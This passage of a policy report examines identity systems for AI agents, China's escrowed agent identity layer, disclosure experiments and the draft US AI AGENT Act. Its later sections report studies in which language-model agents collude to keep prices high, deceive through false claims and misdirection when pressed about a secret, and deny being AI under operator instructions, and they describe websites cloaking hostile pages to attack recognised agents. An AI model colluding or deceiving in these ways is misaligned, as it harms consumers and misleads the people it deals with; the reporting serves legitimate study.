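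None of this makes Cloudflare's technical arguments wrong, and it has published designs that would reduce what it and its customers learn about visitors. Web Bot Auth also doesn't depend on the company, because any site can fetch a public key and check a signature. The anonymous designs, ARC and ACT, are currently less independent because the site that checks a credential needs the issuer's private key, so only sites that use Cloudflare could accept a credential that Cloudflare had issued. Cloudflare acknowledges this limitation and says that versions anyone could check are possible but would require more computation. Until sites adopt such versions, a company that already carries traffic for many websites has a large advantage as an issuer, since its credentials would work at all of them immediately.

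## China's national identity layer for AI agents

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes an identity system for AI agents built by Chinese state bodies. Like anonymous credentials, the system hides an agent's principal from websites, but it lets a legal authority recover the principal's name, which anonymous credentials don't allow even when a bot commits a serious crime. It is identity escrow on a national scale, with two government agencies each holding half of the link between an agent and a person.

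Four insiders wrote the paper. Yifan He's company helped develop the system and owns part of the joint venture that runs it, and the other three work for state bodies that take part in it. They published in July 2026, before the planned launch, and reported no measurements. Outsiders can't inspect the system, so the paper is most persuasive where they admit its weaknesses, which they do at length.

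### Binding an agent to a person

The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees China's police, already runs a national service for proving identity online. The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under the state planning commission, keeps the records of agents. Suppose a woman named Zhou wants an agent to sell used laboratory equipment for her.

1. Zhou opens SIC's application, which sends her to the ministry's service. The ministry checks her identity, including a scan of her face.
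2. The ministry sends SIC a confirmation that she is a real person and a *pairwise reference*, a number that stands for Zhou only in her dealings with SIC. Any other organisation would get a different number for her.
3. SIC gives Zhou a digital identifier without learning her name. She goes through these first three steps only once.
4. She installs a connector, a program supplied by SIC, on her own computer or phone. Her agent has a pair of keys and never gives out the private one.
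5. SIC registers the agent's public key and issues a credential that links the key to Zhou's identifier. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.

When a marketplace asks for proof, the agent uses the credential to show that it acts for a verified person or organisation. The proof does not include Zhou's name, her pairwise reference or her digital identifier.

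| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Zhou's name and pairwise reference | Which agents are hers |
| SIC | Her pairwise reference and digital identifier, and her agents' keys and addresses | Her name |
| CNNIC | The agent's address, public key and network location | Any link to Zhou |
| Marketplace | The agent's address, its proofs and whatever details it chose to show | Zhou's name and which other agents are hers |

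The national register of organisations takes the ministry's role when an agent belongs to a company. If an agent creates sub-agents that use the same connector, they all share its key, so a trace can identify the group but not the individual agent that acted.

The system protects a person's name better than it protects their agent's activities. An agent has the same address everywhere, so the services it uses could combine their records of it. He and colleagues accept that an agent that books appointments for one household may reveal which household it serves. Marlow Pumps, the secret bidder in the earlier example, would have to link a separate agent for each seller to prevent the sellers from combining their records.

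### Tracing a fraudulent sale

Suppose Zhou's agent takes 14,000 yuan for a microscope that doesn't exist. The marketplace can't tell the buyer who Zhou is, because it doesn't know. The buyer has to persuade a legal authority to trace her:

1. The authority obtains the marketplace's record of the sale, by order if necessary. The record shows the agent's address and a valid proof.
2. It compels SIC to hand over the pairwise reference linked to that agent.
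3. It compels the Ministry of Public Security to name the person to whom the reference belongs.

Only the authority learns both Zhou's name and which agent led to her. SIC does not learn her name, and the ministry does not learn which agent it was. Neither agency can tell Zhou that someone has identified her, so she finds out only if the authority tells her.

In this case the payment might lead to Zhou sooner than a trace would, since banks already verify their customers. A trace is more useful when there is no payment, for example if an agent posts something libelous. But it works only if the agent proved its identity to a service that kept the record. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no reason to identify themselves.

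### How closely to record an agent's actions

He and colleagues use the term *accountability surface* for the set of actions that leave a stored record tied to a bound agent. Suppose Zhou's agent opens one session with the marketplace, makes 20 calls in that session and sends five messages per call.

| Level of recording | Identity records | What the buyer could prove |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nothing from the identity system |
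| Per session | 1 | The agent was connected that afternoon |
| Per call | 20 | The agent made the call that placed the offer |
| Per message | 100 | The agent wrote that the microscope was in stock |

Finer records strengthen attribution but make the agent's actions easier to link. A record for every call gives the marketplace a dated history of what the agent did there. The marketplace could build much of this history from its ordinary logs, but the proofs make the history more credible to anyone who buys the data or demands it in court.

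The Chinese system records each call to a service that requires a record, but other services can accept agents without proof. He and colleagues had not decided whether agents would also sign each message. If the agents don't, Zhou could admit that her agent made the call but claim that the marketplace altered the text.

Checking each call also lets SIC cut off a bad agent quickly. A withdrawn credential fails at the next call that requires proof. If the check happened only once per session, the agent could continue until it disconnected. A service could reasonably require nothing when an agent reads a public page, a proof when it places an order, and a signature on every message when it negotiates a contract.

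### Does a victim need a name?

He and colleagues compare four ways to hold agents accountable: observing their actions, publishing their reputations, blocking harmful actions in advance, and tracing actions to a legal person. They consider all four useful but argue for keeping a tracing path because only tracing has legal force. A full recording of the microscope fraud doesn't give the buyer anyone to sue, a bad review doesn't return the money, and some harm will get past any safeguard.

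A lawsuit normally needs a defendant, but that defendant doesn't have to be the agent's principal. If the marketplace guarantees purchases, it can refund the buyer and then decide whether to pursue Zhou. In many countries a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim, even if the owner never appears. Requiring agents to lodge a deposit before trading could give their victims similar protection.

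Nor does tracing guarantee a remedy. Let r be the chance that a usable record exists, t the chance that an authority opens a trace, and s the chance that the person it finds is responsible and can pay. For a loss of L,

expected recovery = r × t × s × L

With invented values of r = 0.9, t = 0.1 and s = 0.6, the buyer of the 14,000-yuan microscope can expect to recover 756 yuan. A marketplace guarantee that paid nine in ten valid claims would be worth 12,600 yuan to the same buyer. An authority is more likely to trace a fraud of 14 million yuan, but the person it finds is less likely to be able to repay the money.

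He et al. themselves raise the hardest case, the *straw principal*. Someone planning a fraud pays or coerces another person to pass the face scan, or steals that person's identity. The trace then works as designed but identifies the wrong person. The ministry checks each person only once, so a single stand-in can bind any number of agents. If a stand-in costs 1,000 yuan and binds 500 agents, the false identity costs 2 yuan per agent. Requiring a new face scan for every agent would raise that cost, but it would also burden honest users. He et al. expect a black market in verified people, like those that earlier real-name systems produced.

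A stand-in's name still gives the police a lead, because they can ask the stand-in who paid for the scan. But in that case, attributing an agent to a legal person only starts an investigation and does not provide a remedy.

Hiding the principal also weakens the alternatives to tracing. The marketplace can't tell that two agents belong to Zhou, so if it bans one, she can link another and start again with a clean record. SIC can block all her agents through her pairwise reference without anyone learning her name.

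That power needs limits too. SIC is supposed to block someone only at the formal request of an authorised government agency, but it is technically able to act alone. In the connected-car system, both linkage authorities must cooperate before other cars can recognise an excluded one. The paper does not specify which agencies may ask SIC to block a person or how that person could appeal.

### Two agencies under one state

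The central weakness, which He and colleagues concede, is that institutions, not cryptography, keep the two halves apart. Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both agencies, which would let them identify the principal behind any bound agent. No technical control would block an improper order.

It could also do so in bulk. Both agencies' records contain the pairwise reference, so the two sets can be matched on it. If ten million people had linked 50 million agents, anyone with copies of both sets could find the name linked to every agent with one database query. Needing two orders is a real obstacle when the police want one name, but a much smaller one per person if the orders cover everybody.

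The separation is also weaker than it appears, because the ministry that holds the names oversees the police, who investigate most crimes in China. In those cases, investigators would need only SIC's half from outside their own ministry. Biometric Update's *China's project to verify real-name digital ID leans into national blockchain ambitions* reported that the ministry also led an earlier identity scheme, RealDID, in cooperation with a blockchain network that SIC helps to run. Working together makes the agencies poor checks on each other, though it is not evidence of misconduct.

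The division protects against thieves and dishonest employees. Someone would have to steal both the ministry's records and SIC's to match names to agents. This is safer than a single record that holds both, like the FAA's list of temporary aircraft addresses, although the authority's case files will contain both for everyone it has traced.

*Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 report by independent security researchers, raised other objections to state escrow. It argued that systems built to give governments access create attractive targets, add dangerous complexity and set a precedent for more access. He and colleagues believe that their design answers the first objection and part of the second, but admit that it doesn't answer the third. They also cite work by Daza and colleagues (2022) on the danger that whoever can unmask users will do so improperly and without their knowledge. The Chinese system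 is open to this abuse because it has no way to notify the person traced.

Criticism has come from inside China as well. When the authorities proposed the ministry's online identity service in 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, wrote a post comparing it to installing a monitor on everyone's online activity. The post soon disappeared. She was writing about people's own accounts, but the principals of AI agents now use the same service to prove their identity.

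Auditing is difficult because an auditor who could match the two agencies' logs would hold both halves of the secret. He and colleagues suggest an independent oversight body, expiry dates for tracing powers and published totals. Publishing totals would be easiest, since they identify nobody. If SIC handed over 5,000 references in a year and courts had approved only 300 traces, the difference would need explaining. The paper presents all three measures as reforms the system still needs.

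### Who should hold the link

He and colleagues compare three arrangements for the link between an agent and its principal:

| Arrangement | Who can reveal the principal | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-held | The user | The state has no built-in tracing path | A user who has done harm can refuse to disclose |
| State-held | A state that compels the agencies | Tracing doesn't depend on the user's cooperation | The state can abuse it |
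| Cryptographically split | A set number of key holders acting together | One key holder can't unmask anyone | Managing the keys is hard, and missing key holders can block a lawful trace |

A simple example shows how the third arrangement can work. Suppose the secret is 7, and a designer hides it as the point where the line y = 3x + 7 crosses the vertical axis. One key holder gets the point (1, 10), another gets (2, 13) and a third gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7, but a single point is consistent with any secret. Practical systems use much larger numbers, and some let the key holders uncover one name without ever assembling the full key. Each new name then requires their cooperation, whereas copying SIC's and the ministry's tables once exposes everyone in them.

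The paper concedes that cryptographic splitting prevents abuse better. It uses the institutional version because the ministry's service already returned pairwise references, and a cryptographic version would have required rebuilding the national service. It adds that the state would probably appoint the key holders anyway. That is a fair point about China, but elsewhere a court, a data protection authority and a civil society group could each hold a key.

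In the paper, the choice between the arrangements depends partly on whether the principal has more to fear from private companies or from the state. A small trader who worries that a marketplace will copy her business is better off with state escrow, which hides her name from the marketplace. A journalist whose agent collects documents about officials needs to hold the link herself. The choice also depends on how serious the legal consequences of the agent's actions are and whether courts constrain the tracing authority in practice. If they don't, the paper's advice is "do not deploy escrow here."

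This framework addresses the right question but has two gaps. It covers the choice between user-held and state-held identity, but not when cryptographic splitting is justified. It also considers the threat to a single principal, while a national system has to serve both the trader and the journalist. A country could offer both arrangements only if services accepted both.

User-held identity isn't automatically private either. He and colleagues point out that the European Union's planned digital wallets reveal the same issuer signature each time a user shows a credential. An issuer that obtains a website's records could therefore recognise the user, although the law forbids such tracking without permission. An anonymous credential would avoid this.

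The authors decline to say whether China passes their test. They consider this a legal question beyond their expertise, and their positions would make a favourable verdict hard to trust. They predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, so agents' identities will stop working at some borders.

### Launch, rival schemes and voluntary use

He and colleagues expected the system to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. By early December it was still unclear whether it had opened. CNNIC did launch an identity platform for agents with Alibaba Cloud that autumn, but it used a different design. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) reports that the platform ties an agent's identity to the internet's domain name system, uses certificates from two authorities and records registrations in a log that nobody can alter without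 detection.

A third scheme comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) reports that the scheme began trial operation in Xiamen on September 18, after Beijing. The scheme verifies agents, finds their addresses and lets them look up what other agents can do. 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reports that the academy has opened the network to outside users. China therefore has several identity layers for agents, and a marketplace that checks agents' identities may have to support more than one.

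National standards may bring the schemes closer together. In June the market regulator released seven non-binding standards covering agents' identity codes, identity management, discovery and use of tools. 央视新闻 reported in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) that the organisers had issued more than 2,000 identity codes by late July. Ma writes in *The Agent's Architecture* (2026) that the identity-code standard will later become mandatory, but he is a single commentator and gives no date.

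Most of China's other agent-specific measures also rely on encouragement or self-regulation. In May, three agencies issued guidelines to promote the "standardized application and innovative development" of agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In July, 31 companies, including Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, signed an industry pact on how agents collect and use personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

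The most detailed rules on identity came on November 13, when the Cyberspace Administration of China and ten other agencies issued provisions on digital identities that work across platforms. The text, 国信办's *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知* (2026), makes registration voluntary and only encourages the use of these identities for AI agents. The Ministry of Public Security again verifies individuals, but the Cyberspace Administration is to authorise an operator, so the provisions don't confirm that they refer to SIC's system.

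The provisions restrict what companies may do with the identities. A service provider may link a user's identifier to their other accounts only when its business requires it, and only with consent. It may not use records of identity checks for marketing profiles. These limits add to the protection from companies that He and colleagues emphasise, but they don't restrict tracing by the state.

Binding an agent through SIC was also voluntary when He and colleagues wrote. Like other agent IDs, it would become hard to refuse if all the large marketplaces demanded it. The November provisions require identity providers to keep applying for and using an identity voluntary, but it is less clear whether a marketplace may turn away an agent that doesn't have one.

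The law could also change. The State Council's 2026 plan calls for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. He and colleagues write that if a new law made binding compulsory, someone would have to reassess whether the system is appropriate. They would also lose one of their main replies to the charge that the system makes everyone's agents visible to the state, namely that binding is voluntary.

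## Experiments on agents that disclose or conceal what they are

The identity schemes described so far assume that people and agents will treat a sender differently once they know what it is. Researchers have mostly tested this with the simplest identification signal, a statement that the sender is an AI. In two large experiments published in 2019, people cooperated less and bought less after learning they were dealing with an AI. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 found smaller declines or none, depending on how the agent behaved and whether people had time to learn about it.

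### The 2019 experiments

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each can gain by defecting, whatever the other does. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds with either a person or a bot running a learning algorithm. They told about half the players the truth about their partner and misled the rest, which let them separate the effect of what players were told from the effect of how the bot played.

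Players cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with people. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage. This drop lasted through all 50 rounds. The researchers also told 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

Operators therefore have a reason not to disclose that an agent is a bot, and few would do so voluntarily. Players who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so labeling the bot may have reduced players' earnings as well. But the bot was a game-playing algorithm, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can hold a conversation.

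*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019) found a much larger penalty for disclosure in real sales calls. More than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive a scripted call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80%, which would leave the chatbot selling slightly less than an inexperienced worker. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

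Sales fell less when the chatbot disclosed what it was later in the call, so a duty to disclose has to specify when. If operators may wait until the customer has nearly decided, they can comply and lose few sales, but the customer gets little use from the information. Lost sales are also a poor measure of harm, since some customers who declined may have been better off without the product.

### Smaller penalties and reversals

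Disclosure had a much smaller effect on truck drivers. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) studied calls from an automated dispatcher to 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform. Disclosure at the start of the call made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. A driver looking for work probably has more reason to stay on the line than a customer who gets an unexpected sales call.

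Xu and colleagues also gave the chatbot interjections and filler words, which made drivers more likely to respond and to show interest in an order. Results improved even when the chatbot disclosed what it was. If a law regulates only the disclosure, an operator could therefore comply and still offset the disclosure's effect by making the chatbot sound more human.

Disclosure can also hurt the person an agent acts for. In the main experiment in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five two-player games. ChatGPT made some of the decisions on behalf of a player, who still received the winnings. In one game, 74% of people trusted the other player with money when a person was deciding, but only 62% did when they knew ChatGPT was deciding. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 49%.

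People who did not know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT treated the other side much as they treated people, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT. Players handed 41% of their decisions to ChatGPT when the other side could not tell, and 38% when it could. In this setting, a duty to disclose would therefore discourage few people from using an agent, but those who used one would be treated slightly worse. The experiment did not test whether that would change as people got used to dealing with ChatGPT.

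In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) gave people time to learn in three experiments with 975 participants. In each round, a player called the selector could keep ten points or give them to one of two candidates. Points given away were tripled, and the chosen candidate decided how many of the 30 to return. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates a question. Half the candidates were bots running GPT-4o. In the first experiment, the bots returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the human candidates.

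| Selector's choice | No labels, all rounds | Labels, first two rounds | Labels, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bot | 41% | 36% | 54% |
| A person | 45% | 53% | 39% |
| Neither | 14% | 11% | 7% |

Without labels, selectors hardly noticed that some candidates were far more generous, although the bots' messages were more than twice as long as the humans'. They expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from people. They credited humans with the bots' generosity and blamed bots for human selfishness. With labels, selectors avoided the bots at first but came to prefer them. In a version with 18 rounds, selectors who saw no labels increasingly kept their points instead of investing them.

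This is good evidence for a standing duty to disclose, because the label helped people learn whom to trust, and hidden bots made them misjudge other people. But these bots happened to be generous. A label on greedy bots would have taught selectors to avoid them, which would protect the selectors but give operators a stronger reason to conceal that their agents are bots. All the bots also shared one label, so one dishonest bot could have damaged the reputation of the others. Giving each agent its own ID would reduce that problem.

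An agent's conduct can remove the penalty even among strangers. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, ran a prisoner's dilemma with 1,152 people, who met a new partner in each of ten rounds and exchanged messages before choosing. In the main setting, players knew whether their partner was a machine. The agents were purely cooperative, selfish, or "fair", meaning they weighed the common interest but slightly favoured their own. People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with the selfish agents and with the purely cooperative ones, which some players saw as easy to exploit.

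The main results were the same when Wang and colleagues did not tell players what their partners were, so disclosing that an agent is an AI does not necessarily reduce cooperation with it. But the fair agents sometimes broke their promises, and players would not learn this from being told that their partner is an AI.

A label may matter even less in a group. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and one simple bot in each group and labelled the bot either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, every member could put up to 100 tokens into a pot, which grew by half and was then split equally among them. A test on data from 236 people found that the label changed contributions by less than five tokens, although the researchers had not planned that test before collecting the data.

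Players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the supposed AI had contributed and could not reward or punish it. Requiring agents to be labeled has little downside when nobody can see who did what, but it also achieves little. Accountability would require a record of each agent's actions as well as a label.

### Agents told that they face themselves

Labels can also change how AI agents behave. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) used a two-player version of the shared-pot game, in which each player could contribute up to ten points per round for 20 rounds. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing against another AI agent or, falsely, that it was playing against itself.

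Naming the opponent changed models' average contributions by up to about four points. When models were told they were playing against themselves, those instructed to put the common good first mostly gave less, and those instructed to maximise their own points mostly gave more. Llama 4 did not follow this pattern.

The effect depended heavily on the wording. When the researchers rephrased the instructions and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round, the change in GPT-4o's contributions in games between two selfish players fell from 3.0 points to 0.1. In a third experiment, four real copies of the same model played together. Claude Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions gave up to 2.5 points more when it was told it was playing against copies of itself, the opposite of the first result.

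This is a reason to be careful about what an agent ID reveals to other agents. These models had all already been told that they faced an AI, and adding the model's name changed their behaviour in a direction an operator would have struggled to predict. Long and Teplica tested only four models, all now old, in a simple game. They could not explain the effect, though they suspect that a model predicts a copy of itself will reason as it does.

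### Whether identification helps agents collude

Agents that set prices for competing sellers might use identification to find partners they can collude with to keep prices high. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) studies the first step of collusion, in which an agent has to work out which others are willing to cooperate.

Similar agents collude more easily. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that language-model agents that valued future profits kept prices above the competitive level in simulated markets. Three such agents raised prices by 36%, four by 11%, and five by 3%. Language-model agents did not sustain collusion with a simpler kind of learning program because it could not interpret their attempts to coordinate prices.

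If each agent declared its model and its goals, a seller could pick an agent that matched its rivals' agents. The same information would help a competition authority notice that every seller in a market used the same model. A signal that sellers cannot read could still let the authority do this. The experiment did not give agents verified IDs, so nobody yet knows how much difference IDs would make.

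Removing an agent that has colluded may not end the collusion. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had learned to collude for a reward continued after the reward stopped, even when they knew it had. When the researchers replaced one partner, the remaining agent kept colluding. While the reward was still available, collusion formed again around that agent, even with newcomers running on other models. Those newcomers were also language models, which may be why they joined in when the simpler learning program had not.

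Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but partial memory often kept it going. An authority that cancelled one offender's ID and admitted a new agent in its place could therefore see the collusion resume. It would need to know which agents had dealt with the offender and whether they still remembered it, which an ID for the model alone would not show.

### Secrets and false reasons

An agent that identifies itself may still have to keep its principal's secrets. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built a simulated company to see what agents do when someone presses them to explain a choice made for confidential reasons.

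Four employees have their personal agents divide up a project in the company's chat. Alice and Carol are data scientists, and one of them has to work with Bob while the other takes a different task. Each has privately told a colleague that she avoids Bob because of repeated harassment and sexist comments, and has asked that colleague to keep it quiet. Their agents can read these messages. Another agent runs the discussion and repeatedly asks any agent that refuses a task for the actual reason.

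Alice's agent can give a misleading reason, reveal the secret, decline to explain, or give in and take the task with Bob. Taraz and colleagues counted giving a misleading reason as deception. By their definition, an agent deceives if it systematically tries to make someone believe something false, whether or not anyone can show that it intended to. This includes false claims, such as saying Alice is well prepared for a task when her messages show she isn't, and misdirection, in which the agent presents a true but minor consideration as the real reason.

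The researchers tested two closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven open-weight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen families. The main comparison covers 140 agents running on the open-weight models at each level of instruction:

| Confidentiality instruction | Revealed the secret | Made a false claim | Only misdirected | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
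| Medium | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strong | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

Without any instruction to keep secrets, 59% of agents deceived, so confidentiality explains only part of the problem. Adding such an instruction nearly halved the share that did not deceive. The strong secrecy instruction protected the secret almost completely and produced no more deception than the medium one. In another test with 100 agents, adding an order never to lie hardly changed the number of false claims.

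Agents could keep the secret honestly by declining to give a reason, and some did. But in most runs no agent gave in, and only 16 of the 70 groups under the medium instruction filled both tasks. Behaviour also varied with the situation. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases. But when the researchers gave it a convenient excuse, a meeting that Alice could easily have moved, it presented the meeting as fixed in eight of ten runs.

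The conflict was over the agents' reasons, so a duty to declare intent could create it, but a duty to say whom an agent acts for would not. A duty to declare intent should therefore let an agent answer that its reason is confidential, or it will encourage plausible false answers. The percentages come from a single scenario with a very sensitive secret, so they do not predict how often an agent would lie about, say, a price limit.

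### Asking an AI whether it is one

Most models disclose that they are AI when asked, unless their operator has told them to act otherwise. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, asked six models 20 versions of the question under 35 sets of instructions. They repeated each combination ten times and counted evasive answers as failures.

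When the instructions were only to be a helpful assistant, most models disclosed that they were AI nearly every time. When the instructions gave them a human character to play, most disclosed less than half the time. When the instructions told them never to say they were AI, every model disclosed in fewer than 1.5% of written conversations. The researchers then added a sentence telling the models always to disclose when asked, but the rate stayed below 25%.

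Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to answer truthfully regardless of the operator's instructions. An operator can leave a label off a website or a phone call, but would find well-trained behavior harder to remove. The models they tested did not yet have this behavior. Until models do, compliance with a duty to disclose on request depends on operators, including the fraudsters who most want to hide.

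Even if models reliably admitted to being AI when asked, this would help only people who think to ask, and someone who hears a relative's cloned voice on the phone may not. An admission is strong evidence that the speaker is an AI, but a denial means little because a fraudster could use a different model that doesn't admit it. The tests used single questions in English and older models such as GPT-4o, so today's rates may differ.

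### Hostile pages for recognised agents

Being recognized can also expose an agent to attack. A website can examine a visitor's browser and device and show different pages to different visitors, a practice called cloaking. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a site could use cloaking to show hostile content only to AI agents. A person who later checked the same address would see an ordinary page, so the agent's owner might never discover what had gone wrong.

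A duty to identify would add less to this danger than it seems, because sites can already recognise many agents that don't identify themselves. For *FP-Agent*, Ethan Wang (2026) built a test website where people and seven AI browsing agents booked flights, shopped and used a forum. The agents' browser settings were often too similar to tell them apart, but their typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished them from people and from one another. His program detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

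Silent agents are therefore in a similar position to ships that turn off AIS but show up on radar. A declaration would still make an attack easier, because it can arrive with the first request, before the site has sent anything. Without one, the site has to watch a visitor type and scroll before it can judge the visitor's behaviour. The sample was also small, with seven agents on one website, and developers can change how their agents type and scroll.

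### Security scanners that must not announce themselves

Phishing sites imitate banks and other trusted services to steal passwords. According to *A Whole New World*, they use cloaking, which means they detect the automated scanners of security companies and search engines and show them a harmless page, while intended victims see the malicious one. This keeps the sites online for longer.

This trick would be effortless if scanners had to announce themselves. Scanners are therefore the clearest case for allowing undeclared agents, because they can do their job only if they see what an ordinary visitor would see. The evidence does not justify a general right for agents not to identify themselves, because a shopping agent, for example, rarely has the same need. Scanners also visit many innocent sites, whose owners have a reasonable interest in knowing who is using their servers.

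Identity escrow could meet both needs if security companies registered their scanners with an authority. Registration would also make it harder for a criminal to claim that an intrusion was a security scan.

Phishing sites already recognise scanners that do not declare themselves, so a scanner may have to look like an ordinary person's browser to get past the cloaking. This comes close to spoofing, so an exemption would have to permit imitation as well as silence, and limit the imitation to looking for fraud. The scanner could also visit each suspicious site twice, once declared and once disguised, and investigate any important difference between the two pages.

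## Laws that require agents to identify themselves, and their exemptions

Few laws yet require AI agents to identify themselves, and they differ on who should receive the signal. A US bill would require consumers' agents to identify themselves to large platforms, while the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems to identify themselves to people. As of November, China's rules left registration of agents' identities voluntary. The law of war lets armed forces hide from an enemy but forbids them to attack while posing as people protected under that law.

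### Registration under the draft AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on June 29, 2026. The bill covers what it calls custodial user agents, which are programs that a user has expressly authorised to act for them on a large online platform. A platform is large if it has more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, as the biggest shops and social networks do. The bill does not cover an agent that buys only from a small shop.

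Under the draft, a customer's agent would get access in four steps:

1. The agent's provider registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC may let providers register by attesting that they meet its terms. It or an independent certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration.
2. The user authorises the agent for a limited set of tasks and can withdraw the permission at any time.
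3. The agent sends its request through an interface that the platform must maintain for agents. The request has to be verifiable, so that the platform can check that it comes on behalf of that user.
4. The platform gives the agent the same access as the user, or refuses on one of the grounds in the bill.

The draft leaves the method of verification to the FTC and to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would have 180 days to choose or write technical standards. Web Bot Auth could handle part of the verification, since it shows which company's agent is calling, but a platform would also need proof of the customer's permission.

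The agent identifies itself to only one platform, so other shoppers, rival shops and other agents learn nothing from the signal. The platform already knows the customer, who has an account there, and learns only that software is acting for the customer and who supplies that software. In the earlier cost model, the chance that an outsider exploits the signal should therefore be low. Most of the remaining risk comes from the platform.

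A platform may refuse an agent whose provider hasn't registered, one that repeatedly helps with fraud, or one whose user has withdrawn consent. It may also refuse an agent that fails its published security standards, but then it has to report the refusal to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider can appeal. Platforms may charge for heavy use in proportion to its cost, for example when an agent checks a price thousands of times an hour.

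In its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, Warner's office defends registration as protection against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, citing "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app that harvested Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Self-attestation is a weak defence against an app like that, because its developer could have attested to good conduct too. The draft doesn't say whether an agent may start work before the FTC has evaluated it. If it may, a dishonest provider could operate for up to six months on self-attestation alone; otherwise, every start-up could have to wait that long.

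The fine is the stronger deterrent. The FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation, so a provider that sold the data of 100,000 customers would have committed 100,000 violations. But the fine only works as a deterrent if the registration leads to a company that can pay it.

Warner introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the introduced version has the same main parts as the draft. A bill with a single sponsor from the minority party seldom gets far in a few months, and if it doesn't pass in this Congress, it would have to start again in the next, like the aviation bill.

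### People who run their own agents

The draft's definition of a provider includes "a user who operates a custodial user agent on the user's own behalf". Someone who writes a program at home to reorder groceries would therefore have to register, just as Meta would for its agent Muse. In return, a large shop could no longer reject the program just for being homemade. This is a real benefit because platforms have little commercial reason to admit an agent with one customer.

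The drawback is that a private person has to give details to a federal agency before using their own software on their own account. The draft doesn't specify which details, or whether the register would be public. According to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*, people could use the listed providers to establish human ownership of agents. A public list of companies would do little harm, but one that included individuals would reveal who automates their shopping or banking, which might help a thief. The FTC could avoid this by giving each individual a number and keeping the names private, as the FAA does with temporary aircraft addresses.

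Some of the duties also make little sense when the provider and user are the same person. The agent must avoid foreseeable harm to its user, keep records for its user and act as carefully as a prudent person would, and nobody can waive these duties. Under a literal reading, a hobbyist who lets an experimental agent waste her own money has violated a duty to herself. The FTC would be unlikely to pursue her, but a platform could file a complaint to get rid of her agent. A narrower bill could drop the duties that protect the user from the provider in such cases and keep those that protect the platform.

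### A data ban that binds one side

The draft forbids an agent from using a customer's data for advertising, profiling, sale "or any other secondary commercial purpose". For example, an agent that reads a family's order history to reorder nappies couldn't sell the information that the family has a baby. Pilots similarly demanded that ADS-B data not be used to charge landing fees.

But the ban applies to the agent, not to the platform that receives the identification signal. The platform could record which customers use agents, which provider each customer prefers and how many rival prices the agent checks, and use this information to target advertising or set prices. The draft's duties don't cover this use, though existing privacy laws would still apply.

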